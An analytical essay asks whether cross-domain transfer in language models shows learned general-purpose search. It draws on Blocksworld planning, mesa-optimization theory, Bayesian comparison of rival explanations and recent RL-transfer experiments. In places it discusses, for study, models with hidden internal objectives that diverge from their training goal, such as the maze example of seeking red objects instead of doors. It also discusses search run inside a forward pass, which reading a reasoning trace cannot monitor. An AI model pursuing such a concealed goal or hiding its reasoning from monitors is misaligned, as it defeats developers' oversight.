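# Cross-domain transfer as evidence of learned general-purpose search

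## What search, heuristics and transfer mean

Cross-domain transfer is a change in an AI model's performance on one kind of task that results from training on another kind. For example, a language model trained on mathematics problems might get better at logic puzzles. One explanation would be that it has learned a general method of search, which means considering possible actions, predicting their results and choosing by how well the results meet a goal, whatever the goal is. A more modest explanation is that the model has learned many narrow rules, or a few habits such as checking an answer, that happen to be useful for both kinds of task. The question is how far transfer can help distinguish these explanations. This matters for AI safety because a system that searches has an internal objective, and Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) warned in *Risks from Learned Optimization in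 Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that this objective may differ from the one its developers trained it on.

### One puzzle, three methods

Blocksworld is a planning problem about stacking blocks on a table. *Photo-Realistic Blocksworld Dataset* (2018) traces it to SHRDLU, a 1971 program by Winograd that took typed commands in ordinary language and called a planner to carry them out. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), a set of planning tests for language models, gives the rules in plain English. A hand holds at most one block. An empty hand can pick up a block from the table or from the top of another block, as long as nothing sits on the block it takes. It can then put the block down on the table or stack it on any block that has nothing on top.

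One of their examples has four blocks. Blue sits on orange, while orange, red and yellow stand on the table. The goal is to have orange on blue, and this plan achieves it:

1. Unstack blue from orange.
2. Put blue down.
3. Pick up orange.
4. Stack orange on blue.

A program can find the plan by search. At the start, the rules allow it to unstack blue, pick up red or pick up yellow. The program works out how the table would look after each action, lists the actions possible next, and continues until a sequence reaches the goal. The rules permit 88 different sequences of four actions. Three of them put orange on blue, because blue can go onto the table, red or yellow, and no shorter sequence works. If the program tries short sequences before long ones, and putting down before stacking, it finds the plan above first.

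A second program takes every tower apart, puts all the blocks on the table, and builds the goal towers from the bottom up, without considering alternatives. Here, only blue is on top of another block, so the program unstacks blue, puts it down, picks up orange and stacks it on blue. This is a general policy, a procedure that solves every instance of one domain without search. *General Policies, Subgoal Structure, and Planning Width* (2023) formally defines a policy as solving a class of problems if it solves each problem in the class.

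Suppose that a language model has learned a pattern from many block puzzles in its training text. When the description has "A is on top of B" and the goal has "B on top of A", the model writes "unstack A from B, put down A, pick up B, stack B on A". Filling in the colours gives the same four lines as before. This is a heuristic, a learned rule that maps features of a situation to a move or an estimate without examining outcomes. It is brittle. If red were sitting on blue, the first line would break the rules, because blue would no longer have a free top. If nonsense strings replaced "on top of" and "unstack", the model might not apply the pattern.

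The methods can produce different plans on a different problem. In another *PlanBench* example, red sits on blue, yellow sits on orange, and the goal is orange on red. Four actions are enough to move yellow to the table and then orange onto red. GPT-4 took six because it also moved red to the table, although red was already free to receive orange. The take-everything-apart policy would give the same six actions, but one plan is weak evidence that GPT-4 was running that policy. A search that stopped at the first workable plan might also return those actions, and so might a heuristic that copied the "unstack, put down" pattern from the solved example in the prompt.

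The policy's only real drawback is wasted moves. Finding the shortest plan in Blocksworld is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast on every large instance. But *Symmetry-Aware Transformer Training for Automated Planning* (2025) notes that the policy never needs more than twice the minimum number of steps, and *Planning by Rewriting* (2011) cites experiments in which its plans were around 1.22 times the optimal length. If a test accepts any valid plan, a model can therefore pass it without search, however many blocks there are. In *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning* (2026), Aichmüller, Hesse and Geffner trained a neural network on Blocksworld instances of fewer than 30 blocks, and it then solved instances of 488 blocks without searching.

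### Search as a property of the mechanism

Different processes can produce the same plan, so Hubinger and colleagues define search by what happens inside the system. They call a system an optimizer if it is "internally searching through a search space" for elements that score high on an objective function that the system explicitly represents. The space might contain plans, strategies, policies or outputs. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger called this definition of optimization "very mechanistic".

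Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle very reliably but runs no algorithm. A human designer did the searching earlier, by going through possible tools to find one that would hold water. The network that handled 488 blocks is much like the bottle cap. During training, Aichmüller and colleagues had it guide a search through possible plans and learn from the results, and afterwards it could choose moves directly. According to Hubinger and colleagues, optimization can happen in the training process, which selects a well-tuned set of rules, or in the trained model, which selects a well-tuned action for the case in front of it. The trained model is a searcher only in the second case.

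A consequentialist here means a system that selects actions because of their predicted outcomes. The search program unstacks blue because it predicts that this will lead to orange on blue, whereas the general policy does so because blue is on top of something, and would do so even if the goal were to put red on yellow.

This definition is clear enough for hand-written programs but harder to apply to trained networks. *Searching for Search*, a post from researchers at the AI safety company Conjecture, observes that people agree on whether a few textbook algorithms count as search but disagree about natural selection, which also narrows a huge space of candidates by how well they do. A network's internal search might also never represent a whole plan. For example, a chess player who looks for threats is searching through constraints on good moves, and anyone looking for representations of complete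 move sequences would miss it. Hudson (2024), in *Searching for Searching for Search*, tried to write a definition that covers every variant, judged the result too broad to be useful, and suggested looking instead for component steps, such as generating options, scoring them or eliminating some. Hubinger and colleagues had themselves conceded that no general and precise definition of "optimizer" exists.

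### General-purpose search

The search program for the blocks puzzle would be only a Blocksworld solver if its rules and goal were built in. In *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2022) describes general-purpose search more broadly, as a process that takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves it. It need not solve every possible problem.

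The central property of such a process is that one can retarget it by giving it a different goal. A route-finding algorithm, for example, accepts any start and any destination. The process can therefore call itself on part of a problem. To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, it can first look for a route to Sacramento, which is the same kind of problem with a different destination. In the blocks puzzle, the procedure that handles the whole problem can also take "get blue off orange" as its goal.

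Wentworth wrote the post partly against a picture of search as "babble and prune", where a system generates complete candidate plans and discards the bad ones. People rarely plan like that. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store looks at the calendar first, because free time is scarce, and chooses the store later, because there are stores everywhere. Leon Lang objected in the comments that something still has to generate options at the lowest level, if only to go through the list of stores. Wentworth replied that this is fine once the big problem has been reduced to small ones, and that most of the algorithmic work is in reducing it.

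Efficient planning of this kind needs rules of thumb, which tend to be specialised. A general process can still plan efficiently if it can make its own. The best-understood method is relaxation, which means dropping some of the constraints, solving the easier problem, and using that solution to guide work on the full one. In a maze, for example, ignoring the walls leaves a straight line to the exit, and the length of that line is a usable estimate of the remaining distance.

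Relaxation works on the blocks too. Pretend that actions can make new things true but never make anything false, so that the hand, once empty, still counts as empty after it grabs a block. From the position after unstacking blue, this easier puzzle takes three more actions. From the position after picking up red or yellow it takes four. A*, a standard search algorithm, scores each position $n$ by

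$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n),$$

where $g$ is the cost so far and $h$ the estimated cost still to come, and it follows up the lowest score first. Unstacking blue scores 1 + 3 = 4. Picking up red or yellow scores 1 + 4 = 5. A* reaches the goal without ever following up those two moves, and nobody had to tell it anything about towers.

Wentworth adds that heuristics tend to depend much more on the environment than on the goal. For a person with a crowded calendar, "find a time slot first" helps with planning meetings, holidays and trips to the cinema. This complicates any test that changes only the goal, because a model could do well on new goals in a familiar setting with very little search if its heuristics still apply.

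Oliver Sourbut argued in the comments that a definition based on inputs and outputs is too broad. It would include a formula that computes the best-fitting line through any set of data points, since the formula takes a problem and returns a solution, even though it does so without weighing any proposals. The objection seems right, so the definition should keep the mechanism. General-purpose search is then a single process that considers actions or plans, predicts their results and selects among them by a goal, and that accepts many goals and domains given a description of each.

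Wentworth also expects training to favour such a process, since one reusable search should take up less of a network than many special-purpose routines. Ivan Vendrov disputed this, arguing that common training methods favour small weights (the numbers that training adjusts), which is not the same as favouring a short description. Vendrov still came to think it more likely that A*-like algorithms emerge inside networks, because there are general ways to make heuristics.

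### What organises the heuristics

Any efficient search uses heuristics because the number of possible sequences grows too quickly to check them all. Finding heuristics inside a model is therefore not evidence against search. The hypotheses differ on whether something in the model uses those heuristics to propose options, predict where they lead and compare them.

The boundary between a learned heuristic and a general policy blurs when the heuristic is very good. Aichmüller and colleagues count a training problem as solved when their search examines no more positions than the finished plan has steps. At that point the heuristic is accurate enough that one can drop the search and take the best-scoring move each time.

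Hudson goes further and treats search itself as a stack of heuristics. A neural network computes each output in a limited number of steps, so it cannot run an open-ended search and has to approximate one with a series of simpler rules. On this view, a network that searches differs only in degree from one that relies on reflexes.

*(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* makes the boldest claim, that learning many heuristics and how to combine them is enough even for human-level AI. Its heuristics are much smaller than the puzzle-solving pattern above. They are simple functions inside the network, such as "if the features for a dog's ears and a dog's snout are both active, raise the score for dog". The post also quotes Rohin Shah, who expected the heuristics of more powerful systems to become more general without ever separating neatly into an objective, a model of the world and a search.

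The first weakness the post lists in the bold claim is that almost any computation breaks down into simple functions if the bag can be arbitrarily large. The claim also leaves room for search, since the post allows that a network may use its heuristics to plan. A chess engine, for example, consists of additions and comparisons but still searches. Shah's version is more informative because it is about how the pieces fit together. In that version, there is no separable search to find or retarget.

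### Transfer, reasoning traces and verifiable rewards

To measure transfer, researchers train a model on one kind of task and compare its performance on another kind before and after the training. The change can be negative. Aichmüller and colleagues study a related ability, generalization to new states, new goals and larger problems within one domain, where the types of action stay fixed. Going from 30 blocks to 488 is an example. In cross-domain transfer the actions themselves change, for instance from stacking blocks to delivering packages, as in Logistics, the other domain in *PlanBench*. A method for taking towers apart doesn't help deliver packages, so a gain in Logistics must have some other source. It could be a general search process, though that interpretation needs its own argument. It could also be a transferable procedure, meaning a reasoning habit such as splitting a task into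 parts, which helps in several domains and need not amount to search. Or the training may have taught the model nothing new and only led it to use abilities it already had, which researchers call elicitation.

A reasoning trace is the text a model writes while working out an answer. Most language models are transformers, networks that pass information through a fixed stack of layers to produce each piece of text. *Searching for Search* points out that this limits how many consecutive steps the network can compute, and that the network has to learn a routine separately for every layer where it needs it. A trace loosens both limits because the model reads what it has written and runs the same layers over it. Search could therefore happen within a single pass through the layers, across the trace, or not at all. Chain-of-thought, the practice of having a model write out its steps, doesn't always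 involve search, although a 2024 lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare lists it among search methods. *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (2024) includes a prompt that gives the Blocksworld policy in words, which is to take apart all the towers, checking each time that the block is clear, and then build. A model that follows this policy writes a long trace without comparing possible moves.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several attempts at each problem, the program marks them, and training adjusts the model's weights to make attempts like the correct ones more likely. The method suits mathematics problems with known answers and code that comes with tests. It also suits planning, because a validator like the one Valmeekam and colleagues use can check automatically whether a plan reaches its goal. If the reward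 depends only on the final answer, the four-action plan for the blocks puzzle would receive the full reward whether it came from search, the general policy or a memorised pattern, and training would reinforce whichever of them the model had used.

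## How transfer could count as evidence of search

Suppose that developers train a model on mathematics problems and it then gets better at Blocksworld, which was not part of that training. Inferring general-purpose search from this result takes an argument with four premises:

1. A model with general-purpose search would show a particular pattern of transfer.
2. Rival explanations make that pattern less likely.
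3. Researchers observe the pattern.
4. The search behind the pattern is consequentialist and belongs to the model.

Premises 1 to 3 work like any inference from evidence to a hidden cause, so they can make the conclusion more or less probable. Premise 4 needs separate support. Even a convincing case for search could leave open whether the search happens inside the network or only in the text it generates.

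### What search predicts

Humans are the best example of search that carries over to new problems. Hubinger and colleagues contrast them with plants, which carry out heuristics that evolution selected. Human brains also run goal-directed optimization, which lets people do things with no precedent in their evolution, such as building computers. Thane Ruthenis similarly argued in the comments on Wentworth's post that real-world agents often face situations too unfamiliar for them to have memorised even a nearly correct response. Where failure is fatal, this favours agents that can work out what to do.

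If a language model uses the same search process to plan tasks with blocks and tasks with packages, training that improves the process in one domain should also help in the other. Replacing "pick up" with a nonsense string should do little harm to its planning, because the process relies on what the action does rather than what it is called. The model should also be able to adapt its plans to a changed rule or goal without further training.

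Search also gets harder as the number of options grows. With $b$ options at each step and a solution of $d$ steps, there are up to $b^d$ sequences to consider. A four-step solution has up to 81 sequences with 3 options per step and 10,000 with 10. Good heuristics reduce the number, but a system that searches should still need more computation or fail more often as options are added. A system that only applies a heuristic, without searching, would need the same computation in both cases.

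The main objection to premise 1 is that a general process may be useless without knowledge of the domain. AI researchers encountered this problem early, with what Allen Newell called "weak methods", which apply almost anywhere because they assume very little about the task. One is generate and test, in which the solver proposes a candidate and checks whether it works. Another is means-ends analysis, in which the solver finds a difference between the current situation and the goal and chooses an action that reduces it. In the blocks puzzle, the difference is that orange is not yet on blue. Stacking it there would fix that, but the hand must first hold orange, and blue is in the way, so removing blue becomes the next goal.

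According to *The Test Incorporation Hypothesis and the Weak Methods*, Newell wanted a theory that treated every problem-solving method as an improvement on generate and test, mainly to clarify how a method's generality relates to its power. Sacerdoti, reviewing early work on automatic planning, judged the weak methods too weak in practice for any significantly complex problem. A model could therefore have a general search process and still fail in a new domain because it lacked the knowledge to search efficiently there.

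Laird and Newell's *A Universal Weak Method* describes a way of organising knowledge that produces suitable search behaviour from whatever the system knows about a task. Such a system would use the same mechanism in every domain but search well in some and badly in others. Uneven performance is therefore compatible with general-purpose search.

Testers can avoid part of this problem by supplying the knowledge. *PlanBench*, for example, states the rules of Blocksworld in full, so ignorance of the rules cannot explain a failure. The model may still lack heuristics, but Wentworth's relaxation method shows that a general process can generate them. Nathan Helm-Burger suggested in the comments that an agent able to generate new heuristics should handle novel tasks far better than one that reuses a few old ones, and that someone should design a test set to distinguish the two. A puzzle with complete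 rules and no surprises mostly tests planning, which Wentworth separates from other parts of problem-solving, such as gathering information and noticing when a plan needs revision.

Premise 1 is therefore plausible in a limited form. Search should transfer when the description supplies the rules and the problem is small enough to solve without expert heuristics.

### Four rival explanations

According to the common-elements theory in psychology, transfer depends on how many features two domains share. Sala and Gobet (2017) defend this theory for human learning in *Does Far Transfer Exist?* By the same reasoning, if mathematics training improves a model's block-stacking, the two tasks probably share something that the training strengthened. That could be search, but it could also be something else.

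The model has learned heuristics tied to familiar words, such as the "unstack, put down" pattern for blocks. Some of these will help in other puzzles that use similar language, but not once nonsense strings replace the words.

A model might have a general policy for each domain, such as one fixed procedure for Blocksworld and another for delivering packages. This could explain how it does well in many domains without search, but not why training in one domain helps in another. A policy might also still work if the actions were given nonsense names. The model could notice that they behave like stacking and unstacking, translate the problem back into blocks, and follow its usual procedure.

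A rival explanation for transfer is that the model has learned procedures that help in both mathematics and planning, such as checking its work or writing down the current situation after each step. This explanation is the hardest to separate from search because the two overlap. A model that writes one plan, finds an illegal step and repairs it is already predicting the results of actions. If it discards failed plans and tries others until one passes the check, it is doing generate and test, a crude form of search. The two explanations therefore differ in how much the model compares alternatives, and there may be no sharp line between them.

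Under the **elicitation** explanation, the model already had the ability from pretraining, when it learned to predict a very large amount of text. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) gives this some support. On short programming tasks, it compares the base version of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, with a version trained further to follow instructions. Both could plan ahead, and the paper concludes that instruction training refined this behaviour without creating it.

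Explaining transfer by elicitation is compatible with explaining it by search, because the ability that later training brings out might itself be search. Elicitation conflicts only with the claim that the later training taught the model to search.

The explanations make different predictions about six kinds of test:

| Test | General-purpose search | Word-bound heuristics | A policy for each domain | Transferable procedures | Elicitation |
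|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained domains | Gains if the description gives the rules | Gains only where the wording is similar | No gain from training elsewhere | Gains wherever the habit is useful | Gains where the original model sometimes succeeded |
| Renamed symbols | Small loss | Large loss | Small loss if the model recognises the structure, otherwise large | Moderate loss | Gains if the original model sometimes coped with nonsense names |
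| Longer solutions | More work, especially with many options per step | Failure beyond familiar patterns | Success continues, with work growing in line with length | Slower decline, because checking catches slips | Gains up to lengths the original model sometimes managed |
| More alternatives | More work, then failure when time runs out | No extra work, and errors when the obvious move is wrong | Success only where a policy exists | Limited help, because checking rejects bad plans without finding good ones | Gains up to the original model's limit |
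| Changed rules | New plans that fit the new rules | Old moves, now often illegal | Failure if the change breaks the policy | Some errors caught in checking | Gains if the original model could sometimes follow new rules |
| New goals | New plans that fit the new goal | Success if the goal resembles old ones | Success for goals the policy covers | Some success from splitting the goal into parts | Gains for goals the original model sometimes reached |

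None of the tests is decisive alone. A model that searches with little time and a model that relies on many heuristics might both fail as the number of alternatives grows. The amount of work each model does can help distinguish them, because a searcher should do more work on harder choices and perform better with more time, which is one of the signs of planning that researchers look for in game-playing networks. But checking also takes time, so a longer reasoning trace is not enough to show search.

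It is fairest to decide before a test how likely the model would be to pass under each explanation. Bayes' rule then gives how much the result should change the probability of each one. Without this step, a sceptic could defend any of the rivals to search after the fact. If the model passes a renaming test, perhaps its heuristics were more abstract than anyone thought, and if it then handles a new rule, perhaps it had a heuristic for that too. This can't be ruled out, but a rival that needs a new assumption after each test can't be used to predict the next result.

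### An illustrative calculation

Suppose that, before a test, a model has a 0.2 probability of having general-purpose search, 0.4 of having transferable procedures and 0.4 of having word-bound heuristics. A tester then replaces every name in a planning problem with a nonsense string. The model would solve the problem with probability 0.8 if it has search, 0.5 if it has transferable procedures and 0.1 if it has word-bound heuristics. All of these numbers are made up for illustration.

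If $H_i$ is one of the hypotheses and $E$ is success on the test, Bayes' rule says

$$P(H_i \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H_i)\,P(H_i)}{\sum_j P(E \mid H_j)\,P(H_j)}.$$

The denominator is the overall chance of success, which here is 0.16 + 0.20 + 0.04 = 0.40.

| Hypothesis | Before the test | Chance of success | Product | After success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose search | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
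| Transferable procedures | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Word-bound heuristics | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

The probability of search has doubled, but nearly all of the gain came from word-bound heuristics, whose probability fell from 0.4 to 0.1. Transferable procedures also became more likely, and they remain more likely than search. Success was 8 times as likely under search as under word-bound heuristics but only 1.6 times as likely as under transferable procedures, so the test barely separates search from transferable procedures.

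Running the same test on another puzzle might add little, since habits that work with nonsense names in Blocksworld will probably work with them elsewhere. A better test would be one that transferable procedures should fail. Suppose the next problem has many dead ends that look promising, and the chances of success are 0.6 with search, 0.15 with transferable procedures and 0.05 with word-bound heuristics. If the model succeeds again, the probability of search rises from 0.40 to 0.75. Passing this test is much better evidence of search than passing the first, even though a searcher was less likely to pass it.

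The calculation also treats the hypotheses as mutually exclusive, although a real model could search in some domains and use heuristics in others. Adding general policies as another hypothesis would make the renaming result even weaker evidence of search, because a model that recognised the disguised puzzle could pass by following its usual procedure.

### When transfer is missing

Human learning suggests that a model without transfer could still have general search. Anderson (1993) wrote in *Problem Solving and Learning* that Newell and Simon's account of means-ends problem-solving could serve as a general description of the structure of human thought. People can apply means-ends problem-solving to puzzles, travel plans and broken appliances. Yet they rarely show what psychologists call far transfer, in which training in one demanding skill makes them better at an unrelated one.

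Sala and Gobet combined the results of experiments on children and young adolescents. Music lessons seemed to improve other abilities by 0.25 standard deviations when the comparison group did nothing special, but by only 0.03 when that group did another activity, which controls for the excitement of novelty and the expectation of improvement. Training in working memory, the ability to hold and use information for a short time, showed a similar drop, from 0.18 to 0.05. This training still improved performance on other memory tasks by 0.44 standard deviations when the comparison group did another activity, so the training itself worked.

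A wider analysis, described by Gobet and Sala in *Cognitive training*, reached a similar result. It combined 14 meta-analyses with 21,968 participants. After correction for publication bias, and with only active comparison groups, the estimated far-transfer effects were between -0.03 and 0.02 standard deviations. On music, however, *Near and far transfer* reanalysed data from a later study by Gobet and Sala and reported a significant effect. It objects that they had left out near-transfer results for the music groups but not for the active comparison groups.

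People could have a general ability to search and still show little far transfer, because practice mostly adds knowledge about the task. Strong chess players know tens of thousands of configurations of pieces, which don't help with algebra. Anderson's theory explains improvement through the strengthening of production rules, which link a condition to an action, and many such rules apply to only one kind of task. The general ability may also have been there before training. A person or model that already searched competently might then show no transfer, even if it uses search in every domain.

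The comparison with humans is limited because the experiments measured outcomes such as intelligence, memory and school results after courses of lessons, and did not test for search directly. Training also changes a language model in ways that have no close human equivalent. Still, the human case shows that general search can exist without transfer.

In the illustrative example, a failed renaming test would lower the probability of search from 0.2 to about 0.07. This assumes that a searcher would pass 80% of the time. If a lack of domain knowledge gave a searcher only a 50% chance of passing, failure would lower the probability only to 0.15. Failure would also be weaker evidence against search if the puzzle's new description were merely confusing. People can also take much longer over one version of a puzzle than over another with the same structure, and nobody concludes that they cannot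 search.

### What would count as observing the pattern

Premise 3 requires the same model to pass several of the tests in the table, including some that its rivals would probably fail. A higher score on one unfamiliar test is not enough. If one model handles renamed symbols and a different model handles new rules, the results can't simply be combined as evidence about either model.

An "untrained" domain is usually one that was absent from the latest stage of training. Blocksworld has been a standard puzzle since the 1970s, so a language model may have been trained on many examples of it before that stage. A gain in Blocksworld after mathematics training could then come from eliciting an existing ability or from better use of an old heuristic.

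The research on human training suggests a control for testing whether mathematics problems taught a model something like search. Developers could train a second copy for the same length of time, with the same answer format, on tasks that need no search. If both copies improve equally at planning, the likely causes are things such as following the format or writing longer answers. Comparing the trained model only with its earlier self would not rule out these causes, just as comparing music pupils with children who did nothing does not show that the music itself made the difference.

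Chance can also make studies appear to disagree. Gobet and Sala retell an example in which a computer generated the data for 30 studies of job satisfaction and commitment to an employer, with an average of 40 people per study. The true correlation was always 0.33, but the observed correlations ranged from -0.10 to 0.56, and only 19 of the 30 were significant. Noise also made the size of the organisation appear to matter.

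Gains on planning tests can also be due to chance. If two models each solve about half of their 100 problems, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so a 10-point gain could easily be luck. A team that tries 20 unrelated tests should also expect about one "significant" gain at the usual 5% threshold, even if the training did nothing. Using larger test sets and fixing the list of tests in advance would prevent most of these errors.

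### Whose goal, and whose search?

Suppose that the pattern is real and that search is the best explanation. Premise 4 then adds that the search is consequentialist and belongs to the model. Search as defined here selects actions by their predicted results, but this does not settle the first part, because a planning test normally states the goal in the prompt. Success shows that the model can work towards a goal it is given, as one would expect of a search process that people can retarget, but not that the model has a lasting goal of its own.

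Hubinger and colleagues give an example of how a system's ability can transfer to a new environment even though the goal its developers intended does not. A system learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. During training, the goals "reach a door" and "reach something red" lead to the same behaviour. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects, the system might navigate expertly to a red object instead of a door.

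"Risks from Learned Optimization" also distinguishes the objective that a system's behaviour appears to serve from the objective that the system uses internally to choose actions. Even a bottle cap has an objective in the first sense, if behaving like a bottle cap counts as one. The paper's safety argument assumes that internal search is enough to expect a coherent objective, though the paper concedes that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one. Evidence of search therefore supports a worry about hidden goals, but does not show which goals, if any, a model has.

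If a separate program stores many candidate plans, uses the model to score each one and picks the best, the combined system searches and the model contributes only a heuristic. To count as searching itself, the model must at least generate the options, predict where they lead and choose between them, either in its written reasoning or within a forward pass (one run through the network's layers).

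*What's the plan?* (2026) similarly calls planning explicit when the model's outputs represent the plan, and implicit when its hidden activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) do. Search in a reasoning trace is explicit. For example, the model might write that picking up the red block first leaves the blue one in the way, compare this with unstacking the blue block, and choose to unstack the blue block.

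If a model's written comparison of options guides its choice, we can say that the model searches when it can write out its reasoning. People can then also read at least some of the options and the reasons for rejecting them. But a model could write phrases like "let me try another way" out of habit, after some other process had already settled the answer. One check would be to edit the written reasoning so that a promising option appears to lead to a dead end. If the model then changes its choice, the written comparison probably matters, but this would not show that the network can do the same search without writing.

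Search within a forward pass would support the stronger claim that the network's weights implement the search and can run it without leaving a written record. Reading the trace would then not be enough to monitor the search. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) warns that ordinary tests of behaviour may underestimate such hidden planning. The activations may therefore contain a plan even when the visible text shows poor planning.

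There is good evidence that language models do some hidden planning, though most of it falls short of search. *What's the plan?* counts a model as planning if it represents a later word in advance and that representation influences the words in between. For instance, a model that is going to answer with a word that starts with a vowel should write "an" before it. The paper reports evidence of such planning in 23 language models. A model can plan in this way without comparing several words by their consequences, which search would require.

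*Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) found, in experiments on artificial grammars, path-finding and natural language, that models keep information about correct continuations that they do not use. A search process would need to keep track of alternatives like this, but it would also need to predict where each one leads and use those predictions to choose. A model could hold information about unused continuations without doing either.

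Hidden planning also seems to be inconsistent. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* found that Gemma-2-2B planned on some tasks and improvised on others, with no clear pattern to when it did each, and that it sometimes planned towards wrong answers. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) describes a gap between the planning abilities models acquire in training and the shorter-term planning they show in use. A model that fails a planning test could therefore have the ability but not have used it on that occasion.

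Asking a model to answer without written reasoning can make hidden search more or less plausible. If performance collapses, the model's method probably depended on the written reasoning. If the model still solves problems with many alternatives, search within the forward pass is a serious possibility, but so is a very good heuristic or policy. The Blocksworld network that handled 488 blocks gave its moves without written reasoning, and it was not searching. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to find the candidate actions and predicted outcomes inside the network and show that changing them changes what the model does.

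## Do reasoning gains from reinforcement learning spread to other domains?

Reinforcement learning on one kind of problem often improves a language model's scores on other kinds, and which kinds improve is a clue to what the model learned. If training teaches search, the largest gains should be on problems with a high search demand, where the solver knows no general policy and has to examine many alternatives, unless they are too hard for the model to solve at all. If training teaches transferable procedures, the gains should be on tasks that need a similar style of reasoning. If it elicits abilities from pretraining, the gains should be in subjects that were common in the pretraining text, even those that need little search.

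Logic puzzles help separate these predictions. In knights and knaves, every islander is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. The solver must work out who is who from their statements. With eight islanders, there are $2^8 = 256$ possible assignments. A solver can assume that one islander is a knight, follow the consequences, and assume the islander is a knave if they lead to a contradiction. The puzzle requires almost no knowledge, so a model that had learned to search by doing mathematics should get noticeably better at it.

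### Which domains gain

Most of the experiments used Qwen, a family of openly available language models from the Chinese company Alibaba. In *REASONING GYM*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) built a library of over 100 programs that generate and check reasoning problems. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on one category at a time and tested it on others, with three runs for each comparison. Training on algorithmic tasks raised accuracy in algebra from 23.8% to 52.9% and in geometry from 0.8% to 23.2%. Training on games raised algebra accuracy by 21.8 percentage points.

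The model is unlikely to have carried game-playing search over to algebra, because it seems to have barely learned to play games. Training on other games raised the score on a held-out game only from 0% to 3.3%. Algebra training changed the games score by +0.8 points and logic training by -0.8. The result for games is therefore weak evidence of search, even though the games category includes puzzles and planning.

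Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, compared six domains in a dataset called Guru. They took Qwen2.5 base models, trained only to predict text, and trained them further on 3,000 problems from one domain at a time. Performance in mathematics, code and science improved after training on other domains. Performance in logic, questions about tables, and simulation (working out what a program does without running it) hardly improved unless the model was trained on that domain. The pattern was very similar at 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Cheng and colleagues suggest that pretraining had covered mathematics, code and science so heavily that almost any further training could bring out that knowledge.

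Within mathematics and code, training on other domains raised scores more on easier tests than on harder ones, and did little or nothing for the tests with the lowest starting scores. If the models had learned to search, one would expect the harder tests to gain more, although some of the hardest may have been out of reach for other reasons. Training on logic alone also made the model's answers shorter, whereas a model that had learned to write out more alternatives should have produced longer ones. The shorter answers are only weak evidence against learned search, because better heuristics can also shorten a search.

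Yang, Wang and colleagues found an even sharper contrast in *When Domains Interact* (2026). They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 problems from one domain at a time. The logic data consisted of knights-and-knaves problems, and the puzzle data covered 36 other types of task. MATH500 contains 500 mathematics problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

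| Trained on | MATH500 | GPQA | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

The model scored about 21% on the logic test before training. It scored 97.7% after training on logic, but only 30.3% after mathematics and 25.9% after science. (Elsewhere the paper gives 88.1% for logic training alone, which is still far above the other two.) Mathematics improved whatever the model trained on, and logic training helped almost as much as mathematics training did. If one search process were behind the gains in both logic and mathematics, mathematics training should have improved logic more than it did.

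Yang and colleagues also explain this by pretraining. The explanation is a hypothesis in both papers, since neither team varied how often a domain appeared in the pretraining text. Familiarity from pretraining alone does not predict one result in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which calculates bounds on accuracy after training in one domain and testing in another. Mathematics was the strongest source of transfer but also the hardest target, and training on database queries made mathematics results worse by 4 points. Perhaps the starting model had less mathematical ability left to bring out.

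### Similarity of reasoning

If transferable procedures explain the gains, training in one domain should improve performance in others that call for similar reasoning. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (*Breaking Barriers*, 2025) first compared 18 openly available reasoning models with the models they were built from. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 points in the domains a model had trained on and fell by 3.19 points in the others. Because those models differed in many other ways, they also trained three copies of one 1.5-billion-parameter model under the same settings, one on mathematics, one on code and one on knowledge-intensive subjects, with 40,000 problems each.

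Hu and colleagues pooled each copy's results from the two domains it wasn't trained on and found no significant improvement for any copy. Mathematics training helped somewhat with code, for example raising accuracy on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, from 65.2% to 68.9%. But it lowered accuracy on a set of financial questions from 52.0% to 44.7%. Code training was less useful for mathematics and lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, from 74.7% to 70.0%.

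To measure how similar the domains were, Hu and colleagues labelled each step in a sample of written solutions as, for instance, planning, setting up the problem or carrying out a step. They then compared how often each label appeared, using the Jeffreys divergence:

$$J(P,Q) = \sum_i (p_i - q_i)\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the shares of label $i$ in the two domains. Identical shares give zero. If planning made up 40% of the steps in one domain and 20% in the other, that label would contribute 0.2 × ln 2, or about 0.14. The divergence was 0.18 between mathematics and code, 0.29 between mathematics and knowledge tasks, and 0.69 between code and knowledge tasks.

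The two most similar domains also showed the clearest transfer, as the procedural account predicts. But there were only three pairs of domains, and divergence is the same in both directions, so it can't by itself explain why transfer was not. Training on knowledge tasks produced a small but significant gain in mathematics, while training on mathematics reduced performance on knowledge tasks. The labels are also too coarse to rule out search, because a step counts as planning whether the model compares five options or just states what it will do next.

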